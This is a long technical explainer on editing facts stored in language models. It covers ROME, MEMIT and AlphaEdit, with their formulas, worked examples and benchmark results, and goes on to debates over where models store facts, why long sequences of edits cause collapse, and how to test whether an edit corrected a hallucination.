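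2. **Find the value, v.** Leave all the weights alone, and put an adjustable vector in place of the MLP layer's output at that token. Adjust it by gradient descent, in at most 20 steps, until "Jakub Pachocki" becomes probable after "The chief scientist of OpenAI is". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "OpenAI is a" close to what they were, so that the edit doesn't turn the company into something else.
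3. **Change the matrix.** Replace W with a new matrix, Ŵ, that maps k to v.

Many matrices map k to v. ROME chooses the one that changes the outputs for other keys least, measured by the sum of the squared changes:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- Wk is the value that the old matrix retrieves for the subject, so v − Wk is the correction needed.
- C describes the keys that the layer normally receives. If the columns of a matrix K are those keys, C = KKᵀ. It records how strong each of the 6,400 numbers tends to be and which ones tend to be strong together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles.
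- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying k by it shrinks the parts of k that are common in other keys and enlarges the rare parts.
- The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The column Λ times the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a full matrix, while the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ times the column k is a single number.

The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem with one constraint, Ŵk = v. At the minimum, (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, where Λ is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Multiplying both sides on the right by C⁻¹ gives the first equation. Substituting this Ŵ into Ŵk = v gives Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk = v, and solving for Λ gives the second equation.

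Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Such a matrix has rank one, hence the method's name. In GPT-2 XL, the edit can change all 10.2 million numbers in W, but 8,000 numbers describe it completely: 1,600 in Λ and 6,400 in the row.

### A worked example

We can do the update by hand if each key and value has only two numbers. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and leaves every vector unchanged. Let k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 1).

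The old matrix retrieves Wk = (0.6, 0.8), so the correction is (1, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.2). Because C is the identity, C⁻¹k is just k, and the divisor is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The added matrix is therefore the column (0.4, 0.2) times the row (0.6, 0.8), which has the rows (0.24, 0.32) and (0.12, 0.16). The new matrix has the rows (1.24, 0.32) and (0.12, 1.16). It maps k to

(1.24 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.8, 0.12 × 0.6 + 1.16 × 0.8) = (1, 1),

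as intended.

The same matrix also processes every other key. For the similar key (0.8, 0.6), the added part contributes (0.384, 0.192), which is 96% of the correction meant for k. If that key belonged to another AI company, the edit would also push the model's answer about that company's chief scientist towards Pachocki. The key (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to k, and its output doesn't change. In general, a key q receives a share of the correction equal to (C⁻¹k)ᵀq divided by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk.

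In a real model, C is far from the identity because some directions are much more common among the keys than others. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first number in a key is typically twice as large as the second. Then C⁻¹k = (0.15, 0.8) and the divisor is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.73. The table shows how much of the correction each key receives.

| Key | C is the identity | C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal |
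|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited key | 100% | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 96% | 82% |
| (1, 0), the common direction | 60% | 21% |
| (0, 1), the rare direction | 80% | 110% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0% | −49% |

With the new C, the edit changes outputs less for keys in the common direction and more for keys in the rare one. It also now affects keys perpendicular to k, such as (0.8, −0.6), whose output moves by about half the correction in the opposite direction. Over all the keys that C describes, the sum of squared changes is about a third lower than with the identity matrix. Using C therefore reduces the total damage, but the edit can still damage a particular fact, especially one whose key is unusual in Wikipedia text.

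C also doesn't separate two facts about the same subject. If someone asks who OpenAI's chief executive is, the last token of "OpenAI" produces nearly the same key as before, so W retrieves the new value. Whether the model still answers "Sam Altman" depends on what else v contains. The only safeguard is the penalty in step 2, which applies only to predictions after one phrase, "OpenAI is a".

### The original results on CounterFact

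Existing tests made editing look easy. One of them, zsRE, checked whether an edit left an unrelated fact unchanged, but the unrelated facts were so remote from the edited ones that even damaging methods passed. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. Because the statements are false, a model is unlikely to have learned them in pretraining, so any it repeats after an edit probably came from the edit.

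One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It supports three measurements:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in".
- **Generalization** is the same share on two rephrased prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in".
- **Locality**, which Meng and colleagues call specificity, uses ten prompts about similar subjects that share the old object, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, also based in Ankara. It is the share on which the old object is still more probable than the new one.

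The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low value lowers it sharply. The table gives the 2022 results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning here means ordinary training on the new statement, restricted to one MLP layer. The constrained version also limits how far each weight can move. MEND is a separate network trained to predict suitable weight changes.

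| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% | 25.5 |
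| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 91.5 |

All the methods could make a model repeat the new statement, but only ROME also made it give the new fact when the prompt was rephrased, while leaving similar subjects mostly unaffected. On GPT-2 XL, its score for leaving similar subjects unaffected (locality) was 2.7 points below the unedited model's. The unedited model is a fairer baseline than a perfect score because it also got some of the old facts wrong.

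The scores are more lenient than they look. An edit counts as effective if the new object is more probable than the old one, so 2% for "Glasgow" and 1% for "Ankara" is enough, even if the model would say something else. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL usually produced a much larger gap. The new object led the old one by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt and 63 points on rephrased prompts. The locality prompts all concern other subjects, so they wouldn't show whether an edit to Gazi University's location had also changed its founding date.

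Such problems appear in longer texts. After Meng and colleagues inserted the statement that Microsoft developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. After they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The second text fits the edit but adds a falsehood that nobody inserted. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts. They judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact more often than those from constrained fine-tuning, but found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

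Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will still guess plausible facts without evidence. ROME also edits only one fact at a time (its successor MEMIT can edit many at once), and each edit works in only one direction. A model edited to answer "Jakub Pachocki" when asked for OpenAI's chief scientist may not answer "OpenAI" when asked where Pachocki is chief scientist, and fixing that takes a second edit.

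### Whether tracing finds the right layer to edit

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL and at different tokens in the prompt. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest MLP effects. They took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the pattern also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, editing each at its own layer should work better. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited each with ROME at several layers. They measured success as the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible rise. An edit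 that raised the probability from 20% to 90% would score 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%, so once the layer is known, tracing the particular fact adds almost nothing to a prediction of the edit's success.

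The 0.1-point gain may understate how useful tracing is, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% explained by the layer probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on rephrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9%, and adding tracing raised that to only 30.3%. Restricting the original analysis to the 74 facts that tracing placed in a few layers also made little difference.

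*Does Localization Inform Editing?* also tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. Tracing helped predict edit success most when the task closely resembled tracing itself, which meant training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in edit success.

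Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. Their explanation for the mismatch is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more detailed mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, W turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so at least 4,800 independent directions in its input have no effect on its output. The model's activity along one of these directions may differ between two subjects without affecting the answer. An intervention can link that difference to another direction that does affect the output but is normally inactive, creating a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

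The paper demonstrates this on the smallest GPT-2, using sentences where the model must choose between two names. Changing the activity of one MLP layer along a single direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Without the silent part of that direction, the cut was only 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire activity slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so the layer had not been carrying the information. The paper also shows that ROME edits in a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers are approximately equivalent to such single-direction changes, so an edit can succeed in a layer unrelated to the original fact.

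A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact was stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a case where editing a single attention head worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, even though the behavior was not localized in that head.

There is evidence that an edit's location does affect how durable it is. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) identified the components that look up facts in two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B, and edited only those. The old answers were then harder to recover by changing the prompt than after edits to components chosen by tracing their effects on the output. When the models were retrained on half of the old facts, the other half came back more slowly or not at all. Hase and colleagues measured whether the new answer appeared, so their results don't rule out that location affects how thoroughly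 the old one disappears.

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers, with mixed support from newer models:

- *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original pattern on Gemma 2 2B and chose layers 3 to 10, after also comparing eight candidate ranges by editing 1,000 facts in each.
- *Moir* (2026) found that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. A layer chosen on the base model may therefore be wrong for the assistant.
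- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. This is a single fact, but it shows why a trace of one prompt is a weak basis for choosing a layer.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream.
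- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of a Gemma 3 model. Tracing raised efficacy from 94.8% to 95.2% and generalization from 93.1% to 93.3%.

The high correlation for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, not individual facts. Tracing can suggest a reasonable range of layers for a model. An engineer with enough time and compute should then edit a sample of facts at several layers in that range to test directly which layer works best.

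### Whether a fact sits in one place

The dispute over editing doesn't settle how an unedited model recalls a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process Merkel's name normally and gave the others vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it didn't need those other layers to process Merkel's name.

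They tested 2,000 facts on each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The sets contained about six steps on average in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial lookup of the token vectors. A third of the sets in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, an alternative set also led to the same answer, usually through later layers.

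Hochman and colleagues therefore reject the common view that particular MLP layers store a fact. They suggest that an edit works by changing a step the computation needs, which doesn't have to be where the model stores the fact. Their search shows that other routes can work when an experimenter forces the model to use them, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show the model normally uses those routes.

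*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites evidence that attention may also hold a substantial share of a model's facts. According to the paper, editing methods mostly change MLP layers because attention mixes information from several positions, which makes it hard to confine a change to one subject.

Some results suggest that facts are stored much more narrowly. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in Qwen2.5 7B associated with particular people and things. The evidence is strongest for that model and comes from one dataset, with two prompts per subject. The findings are also compatible with facts being stored across many parts of the model, because a neuron could help the model identify Angela Merkel while many other parts supply her mother tongue.

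Where a model stores a fact may even depend on how someone asks for it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish intermediate versions. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on the same stored fact, a model that could give the fact in one format should also give it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the model didn't do so by the expected point in training.

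They then searched other models for small groups of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a group cut accuracy in its own format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. The search was designed to find groups that affect only one format, so it doesn't show that formats share no components. Multiple-choice questions in particular overlapped more with the other formats.

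Elhelo and colleagues warn that an edit aimed at one prompt format may leave the old fact intact in others. CounterFact's rephrased prompts would not reveal this because, like the edited prompt, they are all sentences for the model to complete. An engineer who has replaced "Ilya Sutskever" with "Jakub Pachocki" as OpenAI's chief scientist should therefore also ask the model an open question, a multiple-choice question and a true-or-false question about whether Sutskever holds the job.

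## Rewriting many facts with MEMIT and later methods

ROME can update one fact, such as the name of a chief scientist, in seconds, but an outdated model may have thousands of facts wrong. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, a method that inserts thousands of facts at once. In one demonstration, they used it to add the winners of the American elections of 8 November 2022 to GPT-J. The edited model preferred the new answer on every edited prompt and on 94% of rephrased ones.

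### One equation for many keys

ROME makes one key retrieve its new value exactly. Doing this for thousands of keys can require very large weight changes, because some of the keys are similar. Suppose the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) has to change by 1 while the output for (0.8, 0.6) stays the same. For the first key alone, ROME would add a row of length 1 (with C as the identity matrix). The row that meets both conditions is (−2.14, 2.86), which is 3.6 times as long and changes the outputs for other keys more.

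MEMIT therefore accepts small errors. It puts the new keys in the columns of a matrix K and the wanted values in the columns of V. It then looks for the change Δ that gives the smallest sum of squared errors over the new keys and the old ones together:

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V − WK

- R holds the correction that each new fact needs.
- KKᵀ summarizes the new keys.
- C₀ summarizes the old keys, as C does in ROME. It is the average of kkᵀ over those keys, multiplied by a weight, λ.

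The derivation assumes that W already fits the old keys as well as any matrix could. At the minimum, the error that Δ adds on old keys balances the error that remains on new ones, which gives ΔC₀ = (R − ΔK)Kᵀ. Collecting the Δ terms gives Δ(C₀ + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, and multiplying on the right by the inverse of C₀ + KKᵀ gives the formula.

The weight λ sets how strongly MEMIT protects old knowledge. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J, which amounts to treating ordinary text as 15,000 old keys. For example, the single key (0.6, 0.8) from before might have an old output of (0.6, 0.8) and a wanted output of (1, 1). If C₀ has 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the key receives 80% of the correction, and its output becomes (0.92, 0.96). If λ is four times as large, the key receives only 50%, and its output becomes (0.8, 0.9). On GPT-J, a higher λ improved locality and fluency but lowered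 efficacy and generalization. The combined score was highest when λ was around 10,000.

### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also spreads its weight changes across several MLP layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a vector that would make the new answer probable if it replaced the vector for the subject's last token after layer 8.

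The software then edits the layers in order, from layer 3 to layer 8. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target. Because this changes the input to every later layer, the software runs the model again before it edits layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap. The edit to layer 8 closes whatever is left. If the gap is 12 units and the layers don't otherwise interfere, each of the six edits closes 2 units.

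In tests, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and locality. Edits to attention, or to MLP layers near the top of the model, worked considerably worse.

### Results with 10,000 edits

Meng and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 false statements from CounterFact into GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. MEMIT inserted each set in one batch, while ROME made its edits one at a time. These were the scores after 10,000 edits:

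| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 67.6 |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 23.1 |
| ROME | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% | 23.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 82.0 |

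ROME's three scores near 50% are a sign of a broken model, because a model that ranks the old and new answers at random gets about half right on all three. The combined score hides this, since it is far higher for the broken model than for the unedited one.

MEND worked for one edit, but its performance declined rapidly from six. ROME did well up to 10 edits but was degrading by 32. MEMIT declined much more slowly. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, generalization was about ten points lower and locality about five points lower than after a single ROME edit.

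A second test used 10,000 true facts from zsRE and was stricter, counting an answer as correct only if it was the model's top choice. MEMIT raised efficacy on GPT-J from 26.4% to 96.7%, and accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 27%. With ROME, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell to 0.9%.

### One batch or a sequence of updates

New facts usually arrive over time, so an engineer may have to edit a model that has already been edited many times. This is called sequential editing, and a new edit can spoil an earlier one. For example, if C is the identity matrix and ROME edits the key (0.6, 0.8) and then (0.8, 0.6), the second edit also applies 96% of its correction to the first key. Editing both facts in one batch avoids this because both keys are in the same equation.

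The number of edits in a published result can be misleading because it doesn't show how many times the weights were updated. Making 10,000 edits in one batch updates the weights once. Making 2,000 edits updates them 20 times in batches of 100, or 2,000 times if the edits are made one at a time.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested MEMIT on GPT-J with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. MEMIT's locality was 63.6%, ten points lower than Meng and colleagues found after 10,000 edits in one batch. The two studies may differ in other details, but a fifth as many edits should have done less damage.

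An operator who has kept the original weights can sometimes avoid sequential editing by adding new facts to the list and applying the whole batch to the original model again. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, including 6.5 hours to find the target vectors. These vectors come from the unedited model, so the operator can save and reuse them. At that speed, adding 100 facts would take about four minutes for the new vectors and an hour to solve the whole batch again. If OpenAI changed its chief scientist a second time, the operator would replace that entry in the list, because a MEMIT batch can't contain two answers for the same subject and relation.

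### Gradual loss, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied what happens when a model is edited one fact at a time. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, and also ran longer sequences with MEMIT. As the edits accumulated, they measured whether each new edit worked, how many earlier edits the model had lost, and how well it did on four language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether two sentences meant the same thing.

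Models edited with either method declined in two phases. At first, they slowly lost earlier edits and did worse on the tasks, though nearly every new ROME edit succeeded. Then they collapsed, losing almost all their earlier edits at once. Their task scores fell to zero, and further edits began to fail. With ROME, the collapse came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the set of facts. With MEMIT, it came after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J and about 4,000 on GPT-2 XL.

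MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but tests that checked only the edits would have missed some of the damage it did. For example, GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before the collapse.

Gupta and colleagues explained both phases by the distance between the edited weights and the original ones, which grew slowly during the gradual phase and jumped at the collapse. A model's layers are trained to work together, so if an engineer keeps changing one layer and leaves the rest alone, that layer's output eventually becomes unusable for the layers above it.

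With ROME, editing a single fact caused the jump. When Gupta and colleagues made the same edit on an unedited model, it still disabled the model and moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They called this a fundamental limitation of ROME. MEMIT had no such disabling edits, since the edit that triggered its collapse did no comparable harm when made first.

### The fault in ROME's code

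Two months later, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found a different cause for the disabling edits. ROME's formula uses the same key throughout, averaged over random openings, but the published code used the key from the plain prompt in some places.

The mistake matters because the formula divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. The divisor is always positive when the same key is used in both places, but it can be close to zero when the keys differ. Suppose C is the identity, the averaged key is (0.6, 0.8) and the plain key is (0.8, −0.5). The divisor is then 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 instead of 1, so the row the edit adds is 12.5 times as large as it should be.

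Using the averaged key throughout removed the sudden collapses. After 5,000 edits made one at a time to GPT-J, efficacy was 97.9% with the corrected code and 62.4% with the original. The edits still damaged the model gradually. Locality was 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model but only 59.5% after all 5,000, not far above the 50% expected from random ranking. The 10,000-edit comparison with MEMIT predates the correction, so the faulty code may account for part of ROME's failure there.

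*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also traced the problem to the mismatched keys and found that consistent keys did not fully solve it. For the facts that had caused collapse, the plain prompt still produced a key very different from the averaged one, so the corrected edit often didn't affect the answer. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised efficacy for these facts to 100% on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but generalization was only 17% and 33%, respectively. This remedy is of little use outside a test because ordinary users don't put random words before their questions.

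### AlphaEdit

MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. AlphaEdit instead restricts each change to directions in which the old keys have almost no component, so the outputs for those keys stay almost the same.

In two dimensions, suppose the old key is (1, 0) and the new key is (0.6, 0.8), whose output needs a correction of (0.4, 0.2). The old key's second entry is 0, so AlphaEdit may change only the second column of W. Adding 0.5 and 0.25 to that column gives the new key's output the full correction, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The output for (1, 0) doesn't change.

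AlphaEdit protects only the old keys, so the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 75% of the correction if it isn't one of them. A second edit could change only the same column, so it might undo the first. If (0, 1) were also an old key, no edit would be possible.

In a real model, AlphaEdit collects 100,000 old keys as the columns of a matrix K₀ and finds the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each shows how strongly the old keys use that direction. The matrix P removes every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and keeps the rest. The update is

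Δ = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less, and the identity matrix I discourages large changes. The two-dimensional example left both of these terms out. Because the cutoff is 0.01 and not zero, even the sampled old keys have only approximate protection.

The table compares the two methods after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, as Fang and colleagues reported them.

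| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |

The gain was largest on Llama 3, where MEMIT had nearly broken the model. AlphaEdit also kept Llama 3's scores on six general language tests at about their original level up to 3,000 edits, whereas the scores under the older methods were falling toward zero by 2,000. But its locality was still 22 points below the unedited model's 89.5%. The proof that sampled keys keep their outputs evidently doesn't extend to all the similar facts that CounterFact tests.

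### An independent retest

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code and obtained almost the same efficacy, generalization and locality after 2,000 edits. They couldn't reproduce the scores for generated text. Their edited models wrote incoherently, and they couldn't tell whether the edits or a fault in the code caused this.

Among the newer models tested, AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, with 99.8% efficacy and 80.0% locality. It failed on Gemma 2 2B, with 45.3% efficacy, possibly because that model rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the token's vector. Efficacy on Phi-3 was 48.9%, but the test barely measured anything there, because the unedited model had already scored 46.4% when a working test should give it a low score.

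Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

All four models performed at the level of random ranking after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free directions may have filled up, but they leave open whether GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 edits is real. For 97.8% of all 10,000 edits to work, at least about 96% of the first 5,000 must work, yet fewer than half did when the model had received only those. An error in the evaluation at 5,000 edits, at least for GPT-J, seems more likely than the model regaining thousands of lost facts by accident.

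The tests of general ability are better evidence that long sequences of edits do harm. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Llama 3 8B's F1 score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Editing facts into an assistant could therefore weaken its safety training, even if none of those facts concern safety.

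### Making longer sequences stable

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared batch and sequential editing on instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked at 10,000. AlphaEdit failed earlier than in the retest, so the safe number of edits evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

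They explain the gap by how far the weights can drift. If each update ignores the earlier ones, the upper limit on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that include the earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, make smaller and smaller updates. If the nth update is at most 1/n as large as the first, 10,000 updates add up to less than ten times the first. Under batch editing, the limit doesn't grow with the number of edits. These limits are worst cases, and a model can lose an ability even if its weights stay within them.

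The paper also derives a sequential update that gives exactly the same weights as a batch update. The sequential update keeps a running summary of all the keys, so storage doesn't grow with each fact. Rounding errors can still build up over a long sequence of edits.

Other methods from 2026 limit the damage in different ways:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that general ability depends heavily on the strongest directions of the weight matrices, known as dominant singular directions, and that repeated edits disrupt them. Their method, REVIVE, protects those directions. They tested it on several models with up to 20,000 edits and report that it largely preserved general ability.
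- Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, edit a small set of components that they identify as relevant to the fact. After 3,000 sequential edits, their Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models maintained their performance on benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that recent methods which survive long sequences all rescale the gradients behind their edits, using statistics from earlier ones. Without this step, performance collapsed immediately. With it, early edits could even help later ones succeed.
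- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) presents GLIME, which trains the model to prefer the new answers. The paper reports better generalization than existing methods and less general damage with about 5,000 accumulated edits.

REVIVE's 20,000 edits are the longest sequence among these, but all four sets of results come from the methods' own developers. Problems can also appear after far fewer edits when the test is harder. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured whether edited models could use new facts while following instructions. Its own method, RoSE, led on Llama 3.1 8B up to 20 edits, with an overall score of 67.3%, but its score fell to 59.2% at 40 edits. The number of edits a method has handled is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work, unless the test resembles the intended use.

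### How an operator can notice damage

The most direct check is to give the model unrelated tasks before editing and repeat them at regular intervals during editing. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used 200 examples per task about every ten edits. If a model gets 80% of 200 questions right, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so a fall of two or three points could be chance. Since the questions stay the same, it is more sensitive to count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right than to compare total scores.

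Repetitive text is another sign. After a ROME collapse, GPT-J answered a prompt about a television show with little except "CBS", repeated dozens of times. Software can detect this by measuring entropy, which is low when a few words or phrases dominate. For example, the entropy of 32 pairs of neighboring words is 5 bits if all the pairs are different and zero if they are all the same. A high efficacy score does not rule out this damage. In the 10,000-edit test on GPT-J, fine-tuning had the highest efficacy of any method, 99.4%, but its entropy score was less than half the unedited model's (294 compared with 622).

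The size of each weight change gives the earliest warning, since the software can calculate it before applying the edit. A change hundreds of times larger than usual is a reason to reject the edit and look for a bug such as the one in ROME's code. The operator should also track the total distance from the original weights, because many small changes can add up. If that distance starts to grow faster or the task scores fall, the safest response is to restore a copy of the model saved before the decline.

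## Testing whether an edit removed the hallucination

An edited model can keep its general abilities and still give the old answer when someone rephrases the question. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets five tests for a correction and illustrates them with the question of who OpenAI's chief scientist is. Suppose the model used to answer "Ilya Sutskever" and an engineer has changed the answer to "Jakub Pachocki".

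| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? | Jakub Pachocki |
| Generalization | Which company has Jakub Pachocki as its chief scientist? | OpenAI |
| Portability | In which country was OpenAI's chief scientist born? | Poland (before the edit, Russia) |
| Locality | Who is the chief executive of OpenAI? | Sam Altman, as before |
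| Robustness | Your answer was wrong. Is Jakub Pachocki the chief scientist of OpenAI? | Yes |

The generalization test also includes a rephrased question, a multiple-choice question and two yes-or-no questions, one answered yes and the other no. Portability questions take up to six steps to answer, and the robustness test repeats the objection up to ten times.

The locality question is harder than those in CounterFact because it concerns the edited subject itself.

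### Starting from errors the model really makes

Older test sets didn't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on three of them. In the table, FT-M means fine-tuning one MLP layer and counting only the answer's tokens towards the loss.

| Correct answers | WikiData-recent | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.4% | 37.5% | 61.4% |
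| After ROME | 97.4% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| After MEMIT | 97.1% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| After FT-M | 100% | 100% | 100% |

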